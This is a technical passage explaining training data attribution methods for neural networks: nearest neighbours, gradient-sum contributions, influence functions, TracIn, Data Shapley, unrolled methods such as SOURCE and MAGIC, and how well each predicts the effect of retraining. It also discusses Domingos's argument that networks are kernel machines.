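Suppose a network has five layers and k is 75, which gives 375 neighbours. If 30 of them are not 7s, and 40% of the held-out examples have at least 30 disagreeing neighbours, the label 7 has a score of 0.4.

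The neighbours classified new images about as accurately as the networks did. They were right for 99.1% of MNIST digits (against 99.2% for the network), 90.9% of house numbers (90.6%) and 93.6% of traffic signs (93.4%). They were also better at flagging unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel showed the MNIST network pictures of letters, its answers had an average probability of 33%, while their average credibility, based on the neighbours, was 6%.

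Papernot and McDaniel examined a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which other researchers had used to study bias related to skin colour. An image classifier labelled it "basketball". The ten nearest training images of that class, measured in the last hidden layer, showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white against a green background.

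They concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the first prediction, along with skin colour. The cropping is better evidence for this than the neighbours are, because changing the input changed the answer. The neighbours only helped them choose what to crop. All the neighbours came from the predicted class, so they could not include images that had pushed the network towards a different answer.

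### Five differences from the gradient sum

| | Neighbours in input space | Neighbours in embedding space | Gradient sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the terms have a sign? | No | No | Yes |
| Do training labels affect the ranking? | No | Only through the network's training | Yes, through the loss derivative |
| Do the terms add up to the output? | No | No | Yes, with the initial model's output |
| Do the terms fade with distance? | Yes | Yes, with distance between embeddings | Not necessarily |
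| What does one need besides the data? | Nothing | The final network | The weights at every training step |

A nearest-neighbour list doesn't give signed contributions, so a picture of a dog near the top of the list for a cat query could have raised or lowered the cat score. The similarities also don't sum to the network's output, so the list doesn't show whether five neighbours account for most of the output or almost none of it. Deep k-nearest neighbours does count labels, but this produces a separate classifier's prediction, which can differ from the network's.

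As with a kernel surrogate, the listed images need not come from the network's training set. Neighbours from another collection could look equally convincing.

The two-step example from the exact path kernel derivation shows how the methods can disagree. The query (1, 1) is at distance 1 from both training inputs, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), but A contributes 0.427 to its output and B only 0.229. The contributions differ because v₁ starts at 1 and v₂ at 0, so training on A changes the shared weight u much more than training on B does.

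This model's embedding is a single hidden number, which after training is 1.385 for the query, 1.187 for A and 0.198 for B. A is now the nearer example, but the embeddings overstate how much more it contributed than B. The product of the query's embedding with A's is six times its product with B's, although A contributed less than twice as much.

### Embedding similarity times error similarity

For the last layer of a classifier, there is an exact relation between the two methods. Let h be the embedding of an input and let each class score be the inner product of h with that class's weights. With cross-entropy loss, the loss derivatives for the class scores form an error vector, r, which lists the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted for the correct class. The loss gradient for the weights of class c is then r_c h. Multiplying the gradients of two examples entry by entry and adding over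 all classes gives

Σ_c (r_c h) · (r′_c h′) = (r · r′)(h · h′)

For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues derive that the inner product of two examples' loss gradients is the similarity of their errors times the similarity of their embeddings. The query has no known label, so they use the network's predicted class as its label.

Suppose the query is the earlier cat picture, with the error vector (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox. Three training pictures have the same embedding similarity to the query:

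| Training picture | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox) | Error vector | Inner product with the query's errors | Cosine with the query's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, easily recognised | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.98 |
| Cat, mistaken for a dog | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | −0.6, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Dog | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.4, 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.84 |

An embedding search would rank these pictures equally. But at these weights, a small gradient step on the misclassified cat would strengthen the prediction "cat" about 32 times as much as a step on the easily recognised cat, and a step on the dog would weaken it.

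With two classes, the error vectors of two examples point in the same direction if their labels match and in opposite directions otherwise. The cosine of the last-layer gradients is then the cosine of the embeddings, with a minus sign if the labels differ. If the embeddings come out of a ReLU layer, they have no negative entries, so their cosines can't be negative either. The top of the gradient list is therefore the same as the list of nearest embedding neighbours with the predicted label.

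A ranking of examples by their contribution to the output matches the nearest-neighbour ranking only if the examples also had errors of similar size and embeddings that changed little during training. Even then, the rankings can differ, because the full tangent kernel also includes the gradients of weights in earlier layers. In the two-step example, the last layer's part of the kernel after training is 1.64 for A and 0.27 for B. The earlier layer adds 1.43 to each, giving 3.07 and 1.70, so their contributions are proportionally closer than the embeddings alone would make them.

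When a network's last layer is linear, the output gradient's entries for that layer's weights are the embedding. Courtois and colleagues point out that if the network classifies all its data correctly, a flat boundary in gradient space can therefore also separate the classes. They confirmed this by training a support vector machine on the gradients of a small network. The support vector machine's decision boundary closely matched the network's.

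### Gradient similarity and distance

Domingos argued for comparing a query with training examples in the space defined by path kernels, rather than by ordinary distance or another simple measure. How much this changes the list of neighbours depends on the task.

Courtois and colleagues trained a small network to tell points on a circle of radius 1 from points inside a disc of radius 0.5. For each of various queries, they found the 100 closest training points, first by ordinary distance and then by the cosine similarity between output gradients at the end of training. The two sets were similar but not identical. In this task, points near each other usually have the same label, so ordinary distance is already a good guide.

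In another task, each input was a row of 64 positions, with ones at two of them and zeros elsewhere. The network had to decide whether the middle position, number 32, lay between the two ones. For a query with ones at positions 10 and 20, the answer is no. Moving the second one to position 15 leaves the answer unchanged, while moving it to 50 changes it to yes. Both new inputs are the same distance from the query, so distance can't be used to decide which should count as more similar.

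The network nevertheless learned to answer correctly for all 2,016 possible inputs. A two-dimensional map of the gradients showed three groups, depending on whether the ones were both left of the middle, both right of it or on opposite sides. Gradients can therefore distinguish between inputs that are equally far from the query by ordinary distance. However, the inputs with the highest gradient similarity were those that shared exactly one position with the query, and these are also the closest by ordinary distance.

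*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* gives clearer evidence against reading the path kernel as a measure of distance. For a network that separated three clusters of points, the kernel between a query and the training points was not proportional to the distance between them. In most directions, it grew as the query moved away from the data. A Gaussian process (a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction) that used this kernel gave lower uncertainty in these distant regions.

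The two-step example shows why. The gradient for the first layer's weights contains the input, so larger inputs have longer gradients. Moving the query from (1, 1) to (10, 10) increases its distance to both A and B from 1 to about 13.5, but also multiplies both contributions by ten, to 4.27 and 2.29.

Domingos suggested that the kernel view helps explain why networks often fail on inputs far from their training data, since kernel methods do so in high-dimensional spaces. But if a kernel fades with distance, predictions far from the data approach the constant b, whereas the path kernel can produce a confident answer there by summing very large contributions. A measure like Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score is therefore a better way to detect queries unlike the training data than the size of the contributions.

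### Long gradients and the cosine

Ranking training examples by inner product can put the same few, those with very long loss gradients, at the top of every list. An example scores higher if its gradient has length 100 and a cosine of 0.05 with the query's gradient than if it has length 2 and a cosine of 0.95.

Such differences in length are common after training. The network fits most examples well, so their gradients are short, but the few it still gets badly wrong, perhaps because they are unusual or mislabelled, have long gradients. Hanawa and colleagues found that in a network trained on CIFAR-10, very long gradients were rare, but the top-ranked examples almost always had them, whatever their class.

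For the MNIST network, switching to the cosine raised the share of queries whose top example had the predicted class from 30% to 99%. It raised the share from 9% to 82% for influence functions, which adjust the gradients for the curvature of the loss before comparing them.

This test favours loss gradients, because they contain the labels. Two examples with the same label always have error vectors with a positive inner product, while those of examples with different labels can have a negative one. Hanawa and colleagues therefore added a harder test. They merged the original classes at random into two new ones, trained networks on these, and checked whether the top example came from the query's original class, which the new labels did not reveal. The results are averages over several datasets and models:

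| Measure | Same class as predicted | Same original class |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine of last-layer embeddings | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of activations in all layers | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Inner product of loss gradients | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Without the labels, the gradient cosine did only slightly better than the activations from all layers. But the activations failed a check that compared the rankings from a trained network with those from an untrained one. On MNIST, the two activation rankings had a correlation of 0.78, so training had changed them relatively little, while the correlation for the gradient cosine was close to zero. This is also a reason for caution about early-layer neighbours in deep k-nearest neighbours, since they may mostly reflect the input and the network's architecture.

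Hanawa and colleagues presented these tests as minimum requirements for explanations that users would find convincing. The tests don't measure whether an example contributed to the output, and the cosine discards information about its contribution. In the table of cat and dog pictures, both cats have a cosine of 0.98, but one has 32 times the effect of the other.

A ranking by cosine does have a useful meaning. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* explains that it ranks examples higher when they change the query's loss a lot relative to how much they change the loss overall. An example that affects everything therefore moves down the list.

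### Gradients and text search in language models

Studies of language models usually compare gradient-based explanations with text search. BM25, the most common choice, scores a document higher the more of the query's words it contains, and gives rare words more weight. It uses only the text, so it returns the same documents for every model that gives the same answer.

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for this comparison. They selected facts that a pretrained model got wrong and fine-tuned it on sentences that stated them, so they knew which sentences the model should have learned each fact from. BM25 found these sentences better than gradients or embeddings did, even after the researchers tuned both methods and corrected the gradients for the optimiser.

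They suggested two reasons. First, queries and training sentences often shared words, which helps a text search. Second, the model may have partly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, in which case fine-tuning changed little and left little for gradient methods to detect. Most of the answer in the gradient sum then comes from the initial model, so a gradient method may be right to rank the fine-tuning sentence low, but the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

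To remove both problems, Akyürek and colleagues also made up 5,000 entities and gave each several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". The methods that use the model were much more competitive on invented facts about these entities, especially when the wording varied.

For real facts, BM25 has kept its lead with newer models. *DATE-LM* (2025) mixed ten supporting examples for each query into a training set of 6,708 and measured what share of them each method ranked in its top 50:

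| Model | BM25 | Embeddings | Gradient inner product | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 78% | 12% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 86% | 45% | 5% | 13% |

The cosine did better than the inner product for both models, but embeddings did better than the cosine for Llama. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, embeddings found 37% and BM25 found 87%.

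Tests with invented facts don't always favour gradients. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with distractors, BM25 recovered 99% of the right documents, while the gradient inner product recovered almost none. Invented names are rare words, which probably makes the search easy for BM25. But gradients caught up after the two scoring changes described earlier, so they did contain the relevant information.

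The format of the text can also affect gradient rankings. *FASTTRACK* (2024) left a gradient method out of one of its comparisons, arguing that gradient similarity is meaningful only if the query and the training data have the same question-and-answer form. The gradient sum does not require this, but the gradient of a training text in a different form may mostly reflect its style, which makes a text containing the relevant fact harder to find by ranking.

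Some recent work on finding the sources of a model's answers relies on search methods alone. *DataDignity* (2026) trained language models on invented encyclopedia articles and tried to identify the article behind each answer. All eleven existing methods it used for comparison were retrieval methods. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adapts text search by representing each text as its BM25 scores against all the training documents, so two texts count as similar if they match the same documents, even if they share few words.

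A method's score also depends on how many candidates it ranks. Akyürek and colleagues ranked only a small set for each query, because computing gradients for every sentence was too computationally demanding. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* showed how much a small set can inflate a method's score. It evaluated TRAK, an established gradient method, by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. TRAK scored 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per query, but only 0.001 among all 19.6 million sentences in the collection. The score on the full collection was so low largely because TRAK did not scale the gradients to equal length and because of the output function it used.

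The same study developed TrackStar, the improved gradient method that lost to BM25 at finding sentences that stated the fact. The researchers also trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved sentence and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. TrackStar did better than BM25 on this measure. Many of the sentences it found did not state the fact but strengthened the model's associations with the names involved or its tendency to give a certain kind of answer.

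## Contribution compared with the effect of removing an example

Training a finished model on a sentence for one more step measures what the sentence would add now. To learn what an example did in the original run, one can add up the changes it made there, or repeat the run without it. The three-parameter example from the derivation of exact sums is small enough to try both. Repeating its two training steps on different data gives these outputs on the query:

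| Training data | Final output on the query |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1.656 |
| B only | 1.201 |
| A only | 1.409 |
| None | 1 |

Removing A lowers the output by 0.455, and removing B lowers it by 0.247. Each effect is larger than the example's contribution (0.427 for A and 0.229 for B), and their sum, 0.702, is larger than the 0.656 increase from training on both. Training on A alone raises the output by 0.41, and training on B alone raises it by 0.20. The remaining 0.05 appears only when both are in the training set, because A raises the shared weight u, which makes B's increase in v₂ raise the output more. Removing either example eliminates the whole 0.05, so the sum of the two removal effects includes it twice.

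A removal effect, as used below, is the output with the example minus the output without it. A positive removal effect and a positive contribution then both mean that the example raised the output.

### The influence function

Retraining once per example is out of the question for a large dataset. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from statistics into deep learning. Suppose training has found weights ŵ that minimise the training loss L, so that ∇L(ŵ) = 0. Now reduce the weight of example i in the loss by a small amount δ. At the new minimum,

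∇L(w) − δ∇ℓᵢ(w) = 0

Let Δ be the shift from ŵ to this new minimum. For a small shift, the gradient of L at the new weights is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Ignoring terms that contain both δ and Δ leaves HΔ = δ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ), so

Δ = δ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(ŵ)

Removing the example completely means setting δ to 1. Multiplying by the query's output gradient and reversing the sign gives

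removal effect ≈ −ℓ′ᵢ · ∇f(x; ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ; ŵ)

This formula looks like one term of the gradient sum, with the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ in place of the learning rate and both gradients taken at the final weights. Koh and Liang explain that H⁻¹ measures how much the other training examples resist the removal. An example has a large effect if it pulls the weights in a direction that would hardly raise the loss on the others.

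"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" illustrates the effect of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, with a simple classifier for the digits 1 and 7. When H⁻¹ was left out of the calculation, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative and so neither are the inner products between images. Many of those training images were harmful once H⁻¹ was included.

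The derivation assumes that training has reached the exact minimum, that the loss is twice differentiable, and that it is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. It also treats removal as a small change. The earlier linear model with one weight and two conflicting examples (input 1 with label 3, and input 2 with label 2) meets every condition except the last:

| Example | Contribution after 10 units of training | Removal effect | Influence function |
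|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, label 3 | 16.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Input 2, label 2 | −14.88 | −1.60 | −0.32 |

The influence function is inaccurate for the second example because that example supplies four fifths of the Hessian, so removing it is a large change. In a dataset of 50,000 images, few examples have that much weight. The contributions are much larger than either removal effect because the two examples kept pushing the output in opposite directions after it had settled.

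Koh and Liang compared their estimates with real retraining. For a logistic regression on ten classes of digits, the predicted and actual changes in a test image's loss matched closely for the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence. They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights that had not converged. They added a constant to the diagonal of H, a step called damping, to give H a well-behaved inverse. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. For this network, they measured the actual changes by continuing training from the trained weights with one image missing, rather than retraining from scratch.

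### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, kept the training set fixed and followed the run that took place. Their method, TracIn, has "influence" in its description but estimates contributions, with the query's loss in place of its output. In its ideal form, where each step uses a single example, it adds up the fall in the query's loss over every step that used example i. The scores of all the examples then add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss. For small steps, the score is approximately

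Σₛ ε ∇ℓ(query; wₛ) · ∇ℓ(i; wₛ)

where s runs over the steps that used example i. Because a loss gradient is the output gradient times the loss derivative, each term is the example's contribution to the output at that step, multiplied by minus the query's loss derivative. A positive score means that the example lowered the query's loss. The score requires a label for the query, and late steps count for little if the network has already learned the right answer by then.

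Following every step would mean replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints and treats each example as if training had used it once per checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues tested the first-order and checkpoint approximations on MNIST. The first-order formula for a whole batch had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in a test image's loss at each step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because loss gradients are tiny once the loss has levelled off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

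The checkpoint formula doesn't depend on whether example i was in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues accept this and interpret the score of an example outside the set as the effect it would have had at those checkpoints. So a high score isn't evidence that the network trained on the example.

The main test of TracIn was a search for wrong labels. The researchers changed the labels of a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and ranked every image by its score with itself as the query. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the top fifth for influence functions and for representer points contained fewer than half. This makes TracIn useful for cleaning data, but the test doesn't measure how well the scores predict the effect that removing an example has on other queries.

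### The two formulas side by side

To find the effect of removing an example from one step, we need to know what later training does to the resulting change in the weights. Suppose the weights before step k are off by a small vector d. The loss gradient is then off by about Hₖd, where Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. After the step, the weights are off by

d − εHₖd = (I − εHₖ)d

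where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the change by another factor of this form. For a run of n steps that ends at wₙ, the contribution of example i at step s, taking one query gradient per step, is

−ε ℓ′ᵢ(s) · ∇f(x; wₛ)ᵀ ∇f(xᵢ; wₛ)

and the effect of dropping the example at step s is approximately

−ε ℓ′ᵢ(s) · ∇f(x; wₙ)ᵀ (I − εHₙ₋₁) ⋯ (I − εHₛ₊₁) ∇f(xᵢ; wₛ)

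Both formulas contain the same change to the weights. The first multiplies it by the query's gradient at that step. The second uses the query's gradient at the end of training, carried back through every later step, so it also accounts for how the example altered later updates, including those from other examples. Each later step multiplies the change by a factor that depends on the curvature of the loss. In directions where the loss curves upwards, this factor is normally smaller than 1, so later training gradually undoes the change. Where the loss curves downwards, the factor exceeds 1 and training amplifies the change.

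In the three-parameter example, A's first step adds (0.1, 0.1, 0) to the weights and, with one query gradient per step, contributes 0.200. The query's gradient at the end of training is about (1.385, 1.196, 1.196), and carrying it back through the second step turns it into (1.259, 0.993, 1.159). The effect of dropping A at the first step is therefore about 0.225. Adding both steps gives:

| Method | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B |
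|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.455 | 0.247 |
| Query gradient carried back through training | 0.449 | 0.245 |
| Influence function at the final weights | 1.00 | 1.48 |

The carried-back estimates are close but not exact, because they extrapolate from a small reduction in the example's weight to its full removal. The influence function's estimates are far too large and rank B above A. The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum, but this run stopped after two steps, when both errors were still large. Training to the minimum wouldn't help here. Both labels would be fitted exactly, so the loss gradients would be zero, and H would have no inverse because the model has three weights and only two examples.

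### Ten copies of the same example

In the three-parameter example, the two training examples reinforce each other, so removal effects are larger than contributions. When examples are duplicated, removal effects are smaller than contributions. Suppose the model f(x) = wx starts with w = 0 and is trained for 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 on ten copies of an example with input 1 and label 1. The output on the query x = 1 rises to 0.995, and each copy contributes 0.0995. If we remove one copy and retrain, the output still reaches 0.991, so the removal effect is about 0.004, or 1/26 of the contribution.

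The difference comes from the factors in the removal formula. The Hessian of the ten copies together is 10, so each step multiplies an earlier change by 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9. By the end of training, only 0.6% of a change made at the first step is left. If one copy is missing, the others have slightly larger errors, so their larger updates make up for the missing copy.

Pruthi and colleagues go too far when they consider removal the inferior question on the grounds that the copies together clearly matter even if no single one does. If someone asks whether deleting one copy would change the output, the correct answer is that it would change almost nothing. It would be a mistake to conclude from ten such answers that deleting all ten copies is harmless, since that would bring the output down to zero.

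### Contributions as fair shares

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, give the per-step term a justification that doesn't depend on removal. They treat each training step as a game whose players are the examples in the batch. The payoff for any group of players is the change in the query's loss if the step had used only that group, starting from the weights that training had really reached. The Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a player over all possible orders, is the only way of sharing out the payoff that satisfies four conditions:

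- An example that never changes the payoff receives nothing.
- Two examples that always have the same effect receive the same share.
- When two payoffs are added together, so are the shares.
- The shares add up to the total.

To first order, a group's effect on the query's loss is the sum of its members' separate effects. Each example therefore has the same effect regardless of when it joins the group, and that effect is its Shapley value. This is the same as TracIn's term, apart from the sign. The third condition allows Wang and colleagues to add an example's Shapley values from all the steps, and they call the total In-Run Data Shapley.

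A second-order version includes the curvature of the query's loss and splits each joint effect equally between the examples involved. Applying the same rule to the three-parameter model's output gives exactly the contributions found earlier, 0.427 and 0.229. The results match because the output is quadratic in the model's weights, and averaging the query's gradient along a step also splits joint effects equally.

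The original Data Shapley defines the payoff of each group of examples by retraining on that group. In the three-parameter example, it averages what A adds alone (0.409) and what A adds after B (0.455), which gives A a share of 0.432. The same calculation gives B 0.224, and the two shares also add up to 0.656. They differ slightly from the contributions because in-run Shapley restarts every step from the weights of the real run, so it does not account for how training would have continued without an example. For the ten copies, both versions give each copy a tenth of the total.

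Computing the retraining version exactly takes one run for every possible subset of the training examples. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library for data attribution, points out that this means 2^n runs for n examples, which is infeasible even for tiny datasets. Wang and colleagues add that the retraining version describes the learning procedure on average and doesn't distinguish between two models produced by the same procedure.

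The in-run version takes far less compute. At every linear layer, as in the last layer of a classifier, the inner product of two loss gradients factors into an input similarity and an error similarity, and ordinary training already computes the inputs and errors. For GPT-2 small, the first-order version ran almost as fast as plain training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. The error in predicting the change in loss at a step was generally below 10% for the first-order version and below 4% for the second-order version.

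The main limitation is that one must choose the queries before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also stresses. Someone who wants to explain an unexpected answer afterwards has to use saved checkpoints instead. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method is specific to stochastic gradient descent and doesn't extend directly to Adam.

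### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

Deep networks violate most of the assumptions behind the influence function. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting gap between the estimate and real retraining into five parts. Three of them change the question:

- The formula describes what happens near the trained weights, as if one continued training from there. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
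- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum. If one continues training without the example, much of the change comes from the extra training.

The other two parts are calculation errors from replacing a curve with a straight line and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. The first three parts accounted for most of the gap across regression, image and language tasks.

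Bae, Ng and colleagues then defined the question that the formula does answer, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It asks for weights that raise the loss on the removed example, while the network's predictions on the training data and the weights themselves stay close to what they were. To test this, they removed 20 random examples from MNIST, one at a time, and compared the influence function's ranking of the effects with three alternatives. The numbers are rank correlations:

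| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained weights | Staying close to the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The influence functions were therefore almost useless for predicting the effect of retraining from scratch. Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 contradicts this less than it seems to, because they continued training from the trained weights and looked only at the examples with the largest estimated effects. The negative result also comes from only twenty random removals, which had tiny effects. Still, an influence score for a deep network is best read as an estimate of how the trained network would change if someone removed one example's influence while disturbing the network as little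 as possible. Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that this is enough for many uses, such as finding wrong labels.

### Following a change through training

Unrolled methods use the removal formula with its factors for each later step, so they do not need to assume that training reached a minimum. They can handle networks whose training stopped early, and they can distinguish an example used at the start of training from one used at the end. But a direct calculation needs the weights from every step. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the largest network anyone had applied it to exactly had 300,000 weights.

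Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments, three in most of their experiments, and replaces the Hessians and gradients within each segment by averages from saved checkpoints. For a segment of K steps with a constant Hessian, the factors form a geometric series:

ε[I + (I − εH) + ⋯ + (I − εH)ᴷ⁻¹] = [I − (I − εH)ᴷ] H⁻¹

In directions where the loss curves strongly upwards, the bracket on the right approaches I after enough steps, which leaves H⁻¹, as in the influence function. In nearly flat directions, every term on the left is close to I, so the series adds up to about εK, the length of training, and gradients accumulate as they do in a contribution. The removal effect therefore resembles an influence function in directions that the other data constrain and a plain sum of gradients in directions that they don't. The same analysis explains damping, because adding 1/(εK)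 to the curvature has nearly the same effect as stopping after K steps.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative exactly instead. They start with the query's gradient at the final model weights and work backwards through the training run. At each step, they load the saved state, calculate how the weight of each example in the batch would have affected the query through that step, and carry the gradient back one more step. An efficient schedule for saving and recomputing states keeps memory use manageable. The method also works with Adam because it includes the optimiser's running averages in the state it differentiates through.

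One backward pass computes the effect of every training example on one query, and it takes 3 to 5 times as long as training the network. Each additional query requires another pass. For one query on a small image classifier, the pass took 15 minutes. Two established methods took far longer, but they can reuse most of their work for further queries.

MAGIC also needs training to respond smoothly to the weights of the examples. If slightly changing one example's weight completely changes the course of training, no simple formula can predict the result. Many standard training procedures are this sensitive, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to modify some of them. Their easiest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initial model, but this leaves the data from those steps out of the analysis.

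### Variation between random seeds

Two training runs on the same data give different networks if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine the random initial weights and the order of the data. Removing one example usually changes the network much less than changing the seed does, so a single retraining mostly measures chance. To measure the effects of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* (2026) trained one full model and 50 models that each left out one of the examples, and repeated this for 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their initial weights and batch order, so that differences caused by chance would largely cancel.

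One response is to fix the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, and ask how a particular network would have turned out if it had trained on different data with everything else the same. This question has a definite answer, and it is usually what people mean when they ask about a specific model. Most other methods estimate the average effect over many seeds, which describes what to expect from a new training run.

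Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the average is too narrow and that one should predict how removing an example changes the whole distribution of possible outputs. They track how the weights respond to the removal through each training run. At every step, they multiply this response by I − εH and add the example's gradient if the batch contains it. Repeating this for several seeds gives a sample of predicted outputs without retraining.

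In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing another most changed the spread of predictions across training runs. The second removal moved the average only modestly but made the runs disagree sharply. A contribution can't reveal this effect because it describes a single run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the unrolled response after long training even if the loss isn't convex. This gives the formula a better foundation in deep learning than its original derivation did.

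### How well the estimates predict retraining

Since single removals are so noisy, researchers usually test groups. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, often 100.
2. Retrain the network on each subset and measure its loss or score on the query.
3. Predict each result by adding up the estimated effects of the examples in the subset.
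4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements, and average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means that the method ranks all the subsets correctly, and 0 is what random guessing would achieve.

Ilyas and Engstrom left out a random 1% of the data each time and kept the seed fixed. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96, while existing methods scored 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, whereas the other methods' estimates had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's score fell when they left out as much as 20% of the data, because a derivative is accurate only for small changes.

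In their version of the test, Bae, Lin and colleagues mostly kept half of the data and averaged each subset's result over 5 to 100 seeds, so their scores aren't comparable with MAGIC's. In tests with a single trained model, SOURCE did better than TracIn, influence functions and embedding similarity on every task. When they trained networks only briefly on data with corrupted labels, TracIn did better than influence functions because it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum, but SOURCE still did best. When they removed a single example instead of half the data, all the methods' scores dropped sharply, which they attribute to noise in the retrained networks.

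The effect of removing data is harder to predict with TracIn in reinforcement learning, where a network trains on the results of its own actions. Removing some early experience changes how the network acts and therefore what data it collects later. *RL-IF* (2026) tracks these longer-term effects and predicted the results of retraining much better than TracIn on two simulated robots.

The LDS is a poor test of whether a method captures the effect of duplicates. It treats the effect of removing a group as the sum of the separate effects, but for the ten copies above, the separate effects add up to about 0.04, while removing all ten together has an effect of 0.995. Random subsets that leave out 1% of the data will almost never leave out all ten copies, so a method could score close to 1 without capturing their combined effect.

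### Choosing between a record and a forecast

Contributions suit questions about what happened during training. If a company wants to divide a payment among the authors whose texts shaped a model, contributions would give equal shares to ten authors who each supplied the same fact, while removal effects would give them almost nothing. Contributions also add up to the total change in the prediction. They are better for finding when in training an answer changed, too, because each term belongs to a particular step.

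Removal effects suit decisions about the data. Someone who asks whether a model would still give an answer without their document wants to predict the effect of removing it, and large contributions can be misleading here, as the linear model with conflicting labels showed. If the question is about one existing model, the prediction should keep the seed fixed. A developer who plans to train a new model needs the average effect over seeds, and perhaps the spread as well.

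Researchers can use contributions to choose which examples to remove, then retrain the model to test the choice. Wang and colleagues calculated in-run Shapley values for a portion of the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that about 16% of the texts had negative values, meaning that they had raised the loss on held-out text overall. After they removed these texts and retrained GPT-2, the model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering by influence functions also helped, but slightly less.

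Neither measure directly shows which examples a model should train on next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper, argues that the examples with the greatest past influence on a model are not necessarily the best for further training. An example may have contributed a lot because the model learned something from it early on. Its loss gradient would then be close to zero by now, so training on it again would change the model very little.

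## Does the sum show that networks only memorise and match?

Domingos used his theorem to argue against a common view of deep learning, that networks work by discovering new representations of their data. A representation is a description of the input that makes the task easier, such as activations that respond to ears and whiskers instead of single pixels. His argument has four steps:

1. A network trained by gradient descent predicts with a kernel-weighted sum over its training examples.
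2. Any model that predicts with such a sum is a kernel machine.
3. Kernel machines match a query against stored examples, using predefined features. In a network, these features are the gradients of a predefined function.
4. Networks therefore don't discover new representations, and they should get worse quickly as a query moves away from the nearest training example.

He added that networks often seem to replay whole training examples and that they perform more like kernel machines than one would expect from their formulas.

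The sum itself holds, and its exact version also covers training steps of ordinary size. The dispute is about what follows from it.

### When a sum makes a kernel machine

*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* uses the standard definition of a kernel machine, in which the coefficients and the constant b don't depend on the query. The kernel must also be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which means it is an inner product of feature vectors. In Domingos's sum, both the coefficients and b depend on the query. He acknowledged this but argued that his coefficients play much the same role as those in an ordinary kernel machine, because examples to which the loss was more sensitive during training get more weight.

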